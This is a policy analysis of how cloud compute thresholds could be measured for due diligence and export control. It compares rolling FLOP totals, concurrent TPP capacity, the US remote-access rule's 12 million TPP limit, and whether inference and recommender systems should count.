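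Egan and Heim note that banks largely ignored the reporting duty until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports and customer evasion then both rose sharply. If customers don't seem to be evading a compute rule in its first years, the reason may be that no one is enforcing it.

Shops and other businesses that receive cash follow a different rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they must add up payments made within 12 months if the payments belong to the same transaction or to related ones. A dealer who sells a boat for monthly cash payments of $4,000 has to file a report after the third. Unrelated purchases aren't added, so the long window doesn't include every regular customer. The closest equivalent for compute would be to add up only the work on one model within a year, but a cloud provider would need the customer's help to do this.

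The window is a calendar month for chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1310.04 Maintenance of records* sets a separate threshold for each chemical, from 1 gram to 40 kilograms in the most closely controlled group, and applies it to each sale and to a buyer's total for the month. The monthly total is meant to catch buyers who collect a useful quantity in small lots. Sellers with several locations must also have a system to detect buyers who spread purchases across those locations to stay under the threshold.

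For domestic sales of acetone, toluene and one other solvent, only the size of each sale counts, not the monthly total. This spares businesses that regularly buy modest amounts of a common product. It is one way to deal with a customer like Fir.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration's archived *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions* explains how exporters should report small shipments that together reach a threshold. The exporter keeps a total for each chemical and each customer, and files when the total meets the threshold or when it expects the total to do so before the end of the month. For a new customer, it must give 15 days' notice before the shipment that brings the total to the threshold.

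The notice period can run past the end of the calendar month in which shipments are counted. If an exporter makes two small shipments by the 15th and files on the 18th for a third, it can ship no earlier than the 2nd or 3rd of the next month. By then the count has reset to zero, so the third shipment may not cross the threshold. A cloud rule that counted compute by calendar year would have the same weakness in late December, when a provider might be halfway through checking a customer whose total was about to reset.

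The European Union requires firms with large positions in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) to put certain derivatives through a clearing house. The clearing house stands between the two parties and covers the loss if one of them fails. Under the amended law, EMIR 3, a firm can calculate its position once a year as the average of its month-end positions over the previous twelve months. A financial firm includes the contracts of its whole group.

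The average is a sensible choice because a position is an amount a firm holds, and adding up twelve month-ends would count the same contract twelve times. Averaging also smooths out peaks. For interest rate derivatives, the limit on a financial group's total is €3 billion, according to Linklaters' *Revised clearing thresholds regime to apply from 10 November 2026* (2026). A group that holds €24 billion at one month-end and nothing at the other eleven averages €2 billion and stays below the limit, while one that holds €4 billion all year exceeds it. The law ties the thresholds to a firm's importance for the financial system, and a firm with large positions all year is probably a more lasting danger than one with a brief spike.

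With compute, a short peak matters as much as steady use, because a customer that trains a model on 50,000 chips for two months still has the model after it stops. Dividing a twelve-month FLOP total by twelve and comparing it with a twelfth of the threshold gives the same result as comparing the total with the full threshold. A provider that recorded only the chips in use on the last day of each month could miss most of a run that started on the 2nd and paused on the 29th.

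Annual calculation would also be too slow for compute. A derivatives firm that finds it is above the limit has to notify the authorities immediately and has four months to set up clearing. A customer using 50,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

The EU has changed which derivatives contracts count toward its clearing thresholds. Matheson's *Changes to clearing thresholds for derivatives users* explains that non-financial firms previously had to include contracts of other non-financial companies in their group, but will now count only their own contracts that don't go through a clearing house. The change took effect on 10 November 2026, but Linklaters expects most firms to first apply the new method in June 2027.

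### The annual allowance for small chip exports

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed small chip exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. A US government notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, described the quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The recipient had to notify BIS when it reached the limit. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* adds that the limit applied regardless of the number of shipments, so a supplier could not export more by splitting an order within the year.

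A recipient could receive two years' allowances within weeks by splitting an order between calendar years. The allowance covered about 1,680 chips at 16,000 TPP each, so a recipient that took that many in December and again in January would have had some 3,360 chips, enough to produce about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilization.

A rolling window would have stopped this, but not the slower accumulation. Chips last for years, so a recipient that bought its full allowance three years in a row could hold about 5,000 without ever exceeding the annual limit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out a related problem for inspectors in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which is that the export filings they can consult record cumulative shipments but not what is at a site today. An annual limit on deliveries restricts how fast a recipient's stock grows, unlike an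 annual limit on FLOP, which restricts what a customer does with the chips it rents.

The rule also set a limit for each country outside a group of close allies and a group of restricted countries. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives it as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally have approved license applications below that amount and refused those above it. Because the limit covered three years together, a country could not have used one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, but a country that used up its limit early would have had to wait until 2028 for any new allocation.

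Neither limit ever faced a test, because BIS did not enforce the rule before formally rescinding it in November 2026.

### When a customer's total falls again

A calendar total resets to zero on the same day for every customer, while a rolling total falls gradually, and a customer may not drop back into a lower tier until long after it finishes the work that raised it. Dogwood finishes in March, but its total stays at 1.2 × 10^26 until October, when the first days of its work begin to leave the window. The total falls below 10^26 around the end of that month.

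Small changes in use can move a customer near the threshold back and forth across it. Fir's annual use is about 1 percent above 10^26, so a four-day outage would take it below, and its provider would have to decide whether to stop the closer checks and resume them a few weeks later. The EU's derivatives law avoids this problem by keeping a firm under the clearing duty until it shows its regulator that its positions are below the limits. A cloud rule could likewise keep a customer in its tier until its total had stayed below the threshold for, say, six months.

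Such a delay would not solve a more serious problem, which is that a rolling total can fall while a model's training continues. In the earlier example, a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 1.2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning every quarter, and the threshold is 10^25. If the pre-training fits into one quarter, the twelve-month total reaches 1.06 × 10^25 in the fourth quarter. In the fifth, the pre-training leaves the window and the total drops to 4.8 × 10^24, although a lifecycle count would keep rising. If the regulator wants a provider to keep watching customers that already have powerful models, a rolling total is the wrong basis for ending the checks, even if it works well for starting them.

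Cloud providers could also schedule repeat checks the way businesses report cash payments. After a business reports a set of payments, it counts only new ones and files again when they exceed $10,000. If a cloud provider renewed its check after every further 10^26 FLOP, it would check Fir about once a year and a customer with 50,000 chips about every two months. Every two months seems too often for tracing owners, who rarely change that quickly, but reasonable for asking what the customer is training.

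## Counting computing capacity held at one time

A provider that counts capacity needs no record of past use. It adds up the chips that a customer can use at the same moment:

concurrent capacity (TPP) = number of chips the customer can use at once × TPP of one chip

For a customer with several types of chip, the provider calculates one such figure per type and adds them. Like any TPP figure, the total does not depend on how long the customer keeps the chips or how much it uses them, if at all, so the provider does not need to choose a time window or reset the count each January.

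Dogwood, the company that trained on either side of New Year, used about 19,000 chips, or roughly 304 million TPP at 16,000 TPP per chip. Elm, with its slow 15-month run, held about 122 million TPP, and Fir, the weather forecaster, held 128 million. A threshold of 200 million TPP would put Dogwood in the upper tier on the day its rental began in October, about five months before its rolling total reached 10^26 FLOP. Elm would fall below that threshold, and lowering it enough to include Elm would also include Fir, as happened with the twelve-month total.

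The main advantage of counting capacity is early warning. The provider can finish its checks before it switches on a large cluster, so it doesn't need Egan and Heim's warnings at 50 and 80 percent for that customer. The contract states how many chips of which type the customer gets, and manufacturers publish the chips' speeds, so the two sides have little to argue about. The provider also doesn't have to assume a utilization rate. In the first example, the choice of rate changed the FLOP total by a factor of two and a half.

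### The US threshold for remote access

The volume threshold now in force in the United States is based on computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which put it in a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. The rule has applied since 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

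Under that section, a supplier needs a license if it knows that covered chips are going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. As in the Commerce draft, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The requirement covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, whether they are exported from the United States, shipped from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. Compute used only for commercial recommender systems is outside the requirement. BIS will decide license applications case by case, and the regulations' usual license exceptions are not available.

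A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore restricted, as is a Chinese company that rents chips in Norway.

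National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the section does not apply to chips installed in data centers inside the United States, because they have not been exported. A restricted company could therefore hold far more than 12 million TPP at a US site without triggering the section.

The supplier is often a chip or server company that does not know who rents the hardware. It has to obtain the results of the data center's own checks on its customers and on who owns or controls them. If the data center refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

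The limit still applies after delivery. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs a license. This applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in the original shipment. An operator has to recheck its total each time it signs a restricted customer or expands service to one.

For services that were already running, § 744.24 sets a deadline of 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date. A data center that provided "significant" compute to restricted companies before publication must have a license by then to continue, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify the prohibition that the license would lift or define "significant" for this provision, though the term seems to mean the 12 million TPP. An operator that misses the deadline therefore can't easily tell whether it has broken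 the law or only risks restrictions on its next delivery.

In the rule, BIS refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "SI models", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. According to a footnote, Executive Order 14434 substituted this term for "Artificial Intelligence", so it does not refer to a more capable kind of system. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the technical definitions of the controlled chips have not changed.

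### What 12 million TPP can compute

To convert the threshold into FLOP, divide it by the length of the numbers the chips work on, then multiply by utilization and time. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization:

1. 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at peak speed.
2. 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second in practice.
3. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, this gives 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
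4. Over a year, which is 31,536,000 seconds, it gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

At this rate, a customer needs about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

| Total | Capacity to reach it in 90 days | Capacity to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 51 million TPP (3,200 chips) | 12.7 million TPP (790 chips) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 514 million TPP (32,000 chips) | 127 million TPP (7,900 chips) |

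The US threshold of 12 million TPP is within about 6 percent of the capacity that reaches 10^25 FLOP in a year, assuming 40 percent utilization and 16-bit numbers. This may be a coincidence, and the yearly total changes with the assumptions. It rises to 2.4 × 10^25 at 100 percent utilization, to 1.9 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers at double speed, and to 4.7 × 10^25 with both. A customer that stays under the threshold at one data center therefore cannot reach 10^26 FLOP there within a year.

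BIS did not translate its threshold into hardware, so National Law Review estimated how many units it takes to exceed it.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

With newer chips, the limit is only a few racks. Three racks of B300 chips total about 11.7 million TPP and four total 15.6 million, so a customer that rents whole racks can approach the threshold only in steps of about 3.9 million. Because the threshold does not rise as chips get faster, an order that would have seemed small in 2023, when developers counted H100s, may now exceed it.

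WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" compared with the AI Diffusion Rule's annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP, although that allowance limited deliveries to a recipient and the new threshold limits what restricted companies can use. National Law Review reports that BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts supports about 7,000 of them, or more than 110 million TPP. But the 10 megawatts referred to an entire site, while the new threshold concerns only the part that restricted companies can use.

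### One customer, or all restricted customers together

A data center in Norway rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated companies headquartered in China. Each company can use 6.4 million TPP, and together they can use 19.2 million. Whether the data center's next delivery needs a license depends on whether BIS applies the threshold to each customer separately or to all of the facility's restricted customers combined.

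BIS's wording supports both readings, because it refers to the recipients of computing power in both the singular and the plural. The preamble, the explanatory part at the start of the rule, describes the control as covering data centers that provide significant computing power "to or for an entity" with a restricted headquarters. The summary and the passage on existing services refer to "companies". National Law Review quotes the regulation as covering a data center that "is providing or will provide access" above the threshold, and gives the recipients in the plural.

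That sentence favors a joint count. It is about what the data center provides, which would naturally include everything it provides to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is a sum over a group of chips, and the definition doesn't divide the chips by user. The singular "an entity" in the preamble may only describe the kind of customer BIS has in mind.

The argument for counting each customer separately is that BIS wrote the rule to stop restricted companies from using enough computing power to train or run advanced models. If 40 unrelated companies rent 20 chips each, their combined 12.8 million TPP exceeds the threshold, but none of them could train much with its own 320,000 TPP. A joint count would require a license for the data center serving them but not for one that rents 700 chips to a single Chinese AI developer.

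Law firms' summaries of the threshold use both the singular and the plural. Katten writes of compute for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track the capacity of each customer group. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (Legal 500, 2026), uses "an entity". Greenberg Traurig and WilmerHale write "companies", and Jones Day writes "entities". These are short summaries for clients, so the choice may not reflect a considered view. Morrison Foerster, which also uses the plural, names the "aggregation mechanics" as a key issue on which companies should consider sending comments to BIS.

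Until BIS settles the point, the joint count is safer for an operator. It is at least as high as any single customer's total, so an operator that stays below 12 million TPP on the joint count complies under both readings. It is also easier to apply, because the operator only needs to know whether each customer is restricted. To count per customer, the operator would also have to decide which restricted companies count as the same customer. Until BIS provided a test for that, a Chinese group could spread its rentals over several subsidiaries.

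Chips that several customers share are harder to count. Suppose two restricted companies use the same 700 chips, one by day and the other by night. Counting each chip once gives 11.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, while adding together the capacity each company can use gives 22.4 million. The lower figure fits the definition of aggregate TPP better, since aggregate TPP is a sum over chips.

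Under either reading, the license requirement also affects customers that have nothing to do with China. It covers chips destined for a data center that exceeds the threshold, which, taken literally, includes chips the operator bought for a Norwegian hospital. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to serve restricted customers from separate facilities.

### Linked data centers

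An operator could avoid a per-building limit by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. BIS therefore also counts access across "linked data centers", which are networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The links can be digital as well as physical. If an operator gives a restricted company 500 H100s in Norway and 500 in Portugal, the company has 8 million TPP at each site. If the sites are linked, the count is 16 million and the operator's suppliers need licenses.

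Cloud companies routinely connect their sites, and many let customers move work between them, so the capacity counted depends heavily on how closely sites must be connected to count as one data center. The definition joins sharing, balancing and replicating with "and", which suggests that sites must do all three. An operator might then keep two sites separate by no longer balancing work between them, though this would make them somewhat less efficient. If BIS treated any one of the three as enough, copying backups from one site to another would link them, and a large cloud company might have to treat its whole foreign network as a single data center.

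The clause suits large pre-training runs, which usually need chips that exchange data constantly. It suits reinforcement learning less well, because a developer can generate the model's attempts at sites that share only a customer, and those sites probably aren't linked as BIS defines the term. A restricted company with 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centers would have 112 million TPP and could perform about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, without its capacity at any one data center exceeding the threshold.

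### An older test based on a share of the facility

BIS also relies on an October 2023 control in § 744.23 that covers chips exported for a restricted company. According to the new rule's preamble, this control already applies when such a company buys the chips or remotely uses more than 50 percent of a data center's compute. This threshold is unrelated to the 50 percent ownership rules.

A test based on a customer's share of a data center covers different customers than one based on the amount of computing capacity they hold. A Chinese company that rents 600 chips in a data center with 1,000 holds 9.6 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it is the primary user with 60 percent. If it rents 800 chips in a data center with 100,000, it holds 12.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, but less than 1 percent of the site. The share test is a poor guide to risk because an operator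 can bring a restricted company below 50 percent by adding chips for other customers, without taking any away from the company.

### BIS's reasons and the doubts about its authority

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of rules that already required a license to ship advanced chips to restricted companies anywhere in the world. A company that cannot buy the chips gets much the same benefit from renting them. BIS says advanced models could support cyber-espionage, disinformation, the theft of algorithms, and the development of conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

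National Law Review describes the trade that BIS was responding to. After the United States tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced US chips, and operators there built data centers to sell computing power into China. Import figures alone can't distinguish this trade from ordinary growth or from the suspected smuggling that National Law Review also describes.

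BIS describes the threshold as a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". By the figures above, the threshold is cautious for training, since a company at that level would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. It is easier to justify for running a model, which takes far fewer chips than training one, and for fine-tuning a model someone else has trained. A low threshold also leaves a margin for companies that hold capacity at several unlinked sites.

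The main legal objection rests on BIS's earlier advice that renting out compute is a service outside the export rules. BIS gave that advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's alert on Legal 500. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand BIS's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations. Congress has described the unpassed Remote Access Security Act as expanding that statute, so opponents can argue that BIS lacks this power today.

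BIS has a stronger case when a supplier ships new chips, because it has long required licenses for goods going to a forbidden use. The objection is stronger when a data center already has its chips and signs a new customer, because no chip moves and the rule works only if changing who uses a machine remotely counts as a "transfer" of it. Wiley takes the middle position that BIS has narrowed its old advice without abandoning it.

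Companies also object to BIS's account of the past. BIS maintains that the October 2023 control covered rented compute from the start, which would make some data centers' earlier business illegal, and it encourages companies to report violations voluntarily. National Law Review mocks this as a prohibition that nobody could see at the time, and Morrison Foerster calls such statements contestable. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025, BIS warned that supplying data centers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. It would be strange for BIS to call this a red flag if it already required a license. BIS could answer that the warning also covered data centers where Chinese companies used less than half of the compute.

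The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual remark as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Short rentals, idle chips and changing limits

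If a regulator used this kind of threshold for due diligence tiers, a short rental could put a customer in a higher tier than a much longer rental of nearly as many chips. A customer that rents 760 H100s for a weekend performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP and exceeds 12 million TPP. A customer that rents 740 for three years performs about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 500 times as much, but does not exceed 12 million TPP. A company that trains a model on 50,000 chips for two months would also drop to the lowest tier the day it returned them, although it would still have the model.

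Idle chips count in full, so a bank that reserves 1,000 chips as a backup and never turns them on counts the same as a developer that runs 1,000 around the clock. One argument for counting them is that the bank could start using them tomorrow, but the bank has not trained anything on them.

The provider also has to decide when a customer counts as able to use a chip. Ginkgo, an invented company, has reserved 500 chips. Its account allows it to add up to 400 more on demand, and it has never used more than 600 at once. Its provider has 20,000 chips of the same type that any customer can request.

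| What the provider counts | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Ginkgo has reserved | 500 | 8 million |
| The most Ginkgo has used at once | 600 | 9.6 million |
| The most its account allows | 900 | 14.4 million |
| The provider's whole pool | 20,000 | 320 million |

The account limit best matches concurrent capacity. Because the provider sets the limit, it can keep Ginkgo at 700 chips until it completes the deeper checks. Counting the most a customer has used would require records again, and counting the whole pool would put every small customer in the top tier. BIS's phrase "providing access" seems closest to the account limit, but it could be stretched to cover the pool.

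Customers that reserve chips under a contract also agree to a term, which a provider can use to correct for short rentals. The number of chips times their peak speed times the term gives the most FLOP the customer could perform. At 100 percent utilization, that is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the weekend rental and 7 × 10^25 for the three-year rental. The provider knows these figures when the customer signs, so it could check the three-year customer closely at the outset and the weekend customer more lightly, as long as the weekend customer doesn't keep renewing. Ginkgo's 400 on-demand chips have no term, so the provider would still have to use a running total for those.

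## Whether inference and non-AI work should count

A capacity limit and a twelve-month FLOP total treat a chip the same whether it trains a model, answers questions from the public or forecasts the weather. That is how Fir, which has never trained a large model, reached the top tier. To avoid this, a regulator has to decide which work to leave out, and the provider needs a way to recognize that work.

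Inference runs a model with its parameters fixed. For transformer models, it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because it also involves calculating how to change every parameter. Other customers use the same chips for high-performance computing that involves no AI model. A traditional weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates step by step how air, heat and moisture move between them. But some forecasters now train AI models on past weather, so a provider cannot decide how to treat a customer just from knowing that it forecasts the weather.

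### Count everything, only training, or everything with exceptions

The simplest design counts all work run on a specified list of advanced chips. This excludes most ordinary business computing, since websites, payroll systems and most databases run on general-purpose processors.

A training-only design is closer to what Egan and Heim wanted, and the January 2024 Commerce draft used one for its reports. The red flag that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 also concerned only training. According to Mondaq, a foreign company risked being placed on the Entity List if it trained models for Chinese companies and those models could support weapons or military-intelligence uses. The Entity List is the US list of parties that suppliers generally need a license to deal with.

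A regulator can also count all compute except for uses it exempts. BIS did this in November 2026, when it set the limit of 12 million TPP and exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or app shows each user. A Chinese company that only ran a finished model in Malaysia was outside the 2025 red flag, but its data center's suppliers may now need a license.

The designs give different results for four invented customers. Fir uses 6,000 chips for weather simulation and 2,000 for a translation service built on someone else's model. Hazel runs a social media app and uses 4,000 chips to train its recommender, 3,000 to serve it and 3,000 to run a chatbot. Larch uses 9,000 chips to run a published model for paying clients. Juniper develops models and buys 95 million chip-hours in a year, of which 50 million go to pre-training, 35 million to reinforcement learning (RL) and 10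 million to users' requests. The other three run their chips all year, and the provider counts 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour.

| Customer | Everything | Training only | Everything except simulations and recommenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Hazel | 1.3 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Larch | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Juniper | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

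With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, counting all compute puts all four customers in the top tier. Counting only training puts just Juniper in that tier, while applying the named exceptions puts both Juniper and Larch there.

Fir's total is also too high. Weather simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and an H100 is more than ten times slower with those than with 16-bit numbers. A provider that applies one conversion rate to every chip-hour therefore counts far more operations than Fir performs. Correcting the rate would help, but the provider would first have to know which chip-hours went into simulation.

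### Reasons to count inference

Much of the harm a model can do happens when someone runs it. The capacity in the US threshold, 12 million TPP, is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second at peak with 16-bit numbers. Chips that generate text often wait for data from memory, so suppose they reach only 10 percent of that. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which gives:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 375,000 tokens per second

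An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, this capacity can run 7,500 agents at once, or fewer if they also read long documents. A customer that would need more than a year to train a 10^25 model on these chips could run thousands of copies of an existing one on the first day. This gives the Bureau of Industry and Security a reason to restrict running models as well as training them, although the rule's opening summary mentions only training.

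Heim and colleagues also see a role for compute providers after training ends. Their examples include checking that a deployed frontier system has any license it needs and disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider that ignores inference when it sorts customers into tiers will know little about those running such systems.

Developers also use inference to build models, both to generate synthetic data and in RL. If a developer using RL trains once on every token of the model's attempts, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, or 2 of every 8. Its share of the bill is larger because the chips work less efficiently during generation. At 10 percent utilization for generation and 40 percent for training, the chip time is in the ratio 2 ÷ 0.1 to 6 ÷ 0.4, or 20 to 15, so generation takes 57 percent of the chip-hours.

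For Juniper, that means 20 million of its 35 million RL chip-hours look much like the work of answering users. A provider that recorded those hours as inference would put Juniper's training total at 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26, and Juniper would drop out of the top tier under the training-only rule. The error would grow if Juniper generated several attempts for each one it trained on. Recording the hours as inference would make no difference under the other two designs.

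### Reasons to leave it out

Counting inference would bring companies that have never developed a model, such as Larch, into the top tier, and a low threshold would bring in many more. The tier would no longer be the small group of frontier developers that Heim and colleagues want providers to oversee. If most of the companies in it run translation services or customer-support tools, the staff who check customers will spend most of their time on those companies.

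Counting all work also weakens the link between a customer's tier and what the customer can build. If training makes up a share *t* of a customer's compute, the customer reaches a limit of 10^26 FLOP on all work after using *t* × 10^26 FLOP for training. That is 8 × 10^25 FLOP if the share is 80 percent and 2 × 10^25 if it is 20 percent. A regulator cannot correct for this by raising the limit, because the share differs between companies and changes when a product becomes popular. Suppose a developer trains with 4 × 10^25 FLOP every year while its inference grows from 3 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25. Its total rises from 7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 and it moves up a tier, although it is training no more than before.

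The useful questions also differ. A provider would want to know what Juniper is training and who owns the company. Larch's owners matter too, but so do its clients and the safeguards against their misuse of the model. A regulator could keep separate totals for training and inference, each with its own threshold and checks. That seems better than a single total, provided that someone can separate a customer's training use from its inference use.

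Counting inference also raises the question of whose inference it is. Heim and colleagues' definition of compute providers excludes services that offer ready-made models, so a bank that sends questions to Larch's model is not a compute customer under that definition. BIS goes further, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which quotes the preamble as covering remote access for an unrestricted customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI is the rule's term for AI, and a D:5 company is one from an arms-embargoed country.

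Suppose a Dutch firm rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, which total 16 million TPP, and a Chinese retailer accounts for 1 percent of the requests to the firm's chatbot. The quoted passage gives no method for dividing capacity among a firm's clients. If the data center counts only the retailer's share, it provides 160,000 TPP for a restricted company. If it counts all the chips that the retailer's requests might reach, the total is 16 million TPP, which exceeds the limit. The smaller figure seems more sensible, because otherwise a single client could bring a large international service under the license requirement.

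### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted recommender systems because, in its view, those that online retailers and social media companies use "do not pose the same national security threat". According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a commercial recommender system is an AI tool "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things to users based on user behavior, transaction history or item attributes. The definition excludes any system designed or used to generate novel text, images, audio, video, software or other content, and any system that incorporates such a model.

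The word "exclusively" applies to both design and use, and a tool has to pass both tests. A general language model fails the design test even if a company uses it only to rank products. A purpose-built ranking system fails the use test if the company also uses it to screen job applicants.

The bar on incorporating a generative model may exclude many modern recommenders from the exception. A company can use a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its topic, then rank posts by comparing the lists. If the model was built to write text, the recommender incorporates a barred system, even though users never see any text from the model. BIS may have wanted this, since a company could otherwise call almost any chatbot a recommender by adding a ranking step. But read literally, the bar also denies the exception to companies that only rank content.

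The phrase "commercial products, services, or content" is also ambiguous. If "commercial" describes the content as well as the products, an app that ranks political videos for a state broadcaster may not qualify. Training the recommender probably falls within the exception, because compute used to train a recommender is compute provided for it.

Using the exception requires filing an online report with BIS. According to The Legal 500, the report includes the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the due diligence performed. WilmerHale says that the exporter files it, while The Legal 500 refers more broadly to persons using the exception, which could include a data center operator that starts serving a recommender customer after the chips arrive. Either way, the supplier will need the operator's help, because the report covers the operator's customer.

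The exception therefore removes the license requirement, but someone still has to establish that the customer is restricted, measure its capacity and find out what it runs. No other type of work has this exception, so if a Chinese weather service rents 800 H100s (12.8 million TPP) abroad for simulations, the data center's suppliers need a license.

BIS's reason for the exception is somewhat doubtful, because BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the threats the rule addresses, and recommender systems determine which posts millions of people see. A more practical worry is that a customer can switch a cluster of H100s from ranking videos to running a language model.

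### A recommender and a chatbot on one cluster

Suppose Hazel is headquartered in China and keeps 2,000 of its chips, all H100s with a combined 32 million TPP, in a Norwegian data center with no other restricted customers. Hazel's use of the data center doesn't create a license requirement for the data center's suppliers, as long as the cluster only recommends posts and someone files the report.

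Hazel then puts its chatbot on 500 of the chips. The chatbot generates text, so its 8 million TPP count. According to WilmerHale and The Legal 500, the exception applies when the data center provides computing power "only" for a recommender. If "only" refers to everything the data center provides to Hazel, Hazel loses the exception for the whole cluster. If it refers to each block of chips, Hazel keeps the exception for the other 1,500, and the 8 million TPP stay below the limit.

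| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender on all 2,000 chips | 0 | No |
| Recommender on 1,500 chips, chatbot on a separate 500 | 8 million or 32 million | Depends on the reading |
| Recommender and chatbot share all 2,000 | 32 million | Yes |
| Separate chips, but the recommender incorporates a language model | 32 million | Yes |

The block-by-block reading has some merit, because "exclusively used" describes the tool, and Hazel's recommender is still exclusively a recommender when another program runs in the next rack. But this reading helps only if the two programs run on separate chips. Companies like to pool their chips so that the chatbot can use them when few people are scrolling. BIS counts access to capacity, so every chip the chatbot can use probably counts in full, even if the recommender occupies it most of the day.

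Moving the chatbot onto the cluster later doesn't avoid the rule, because a change of use can count as a transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says this is true even if the equipment stays in the same facility with the same operator. The Norwegian operator could need a license because of software Hazel installed overnight. The firm warns that operators may need to know how customers use their capacity, and that existing contracts may not give them that information.

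A cautious operator would put Hazel's recommender on dedicated chips, block other software from them as far as it can, and require Hazel by contract to give notice before changing what it runs.

### What a provider can see from outside

Providers collect data on their customers' use for billing, marketing, service analysis and optimization. Heim and colleagues expect this data to be enough to recognize large-scale training, but they are judging what providers could build, and a regulator would need measured error rates before relying on this kind of detection. Each piece of evidence available to a provider is suggestive, but it either has an innocent explanation or is incomplete.

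Chip type mainly helps rule out some kinds of work. Some chips have no fast direct links to their neighbors, which makes them a poor choice for a very large training run. But an H100 can do any of the work discussed here.

Network traffic is more informative. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and combine their updates after every step, so data moves between them in regular bursts. A chatbot usually runs as many copies, each on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with the other groups. But a weather simulation also produces regular bursts, because each chip needs the latest values from the chips that handle neighboring parts of the atmosphere.

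A provider cannot conclude from low outgoing traffic that a customer has no users. The 375,000 tokens per second in the earlier example are about 1.5 million characters, or 1.5 megabytes per second before encryption and packaging, which a home internet connection can carry.

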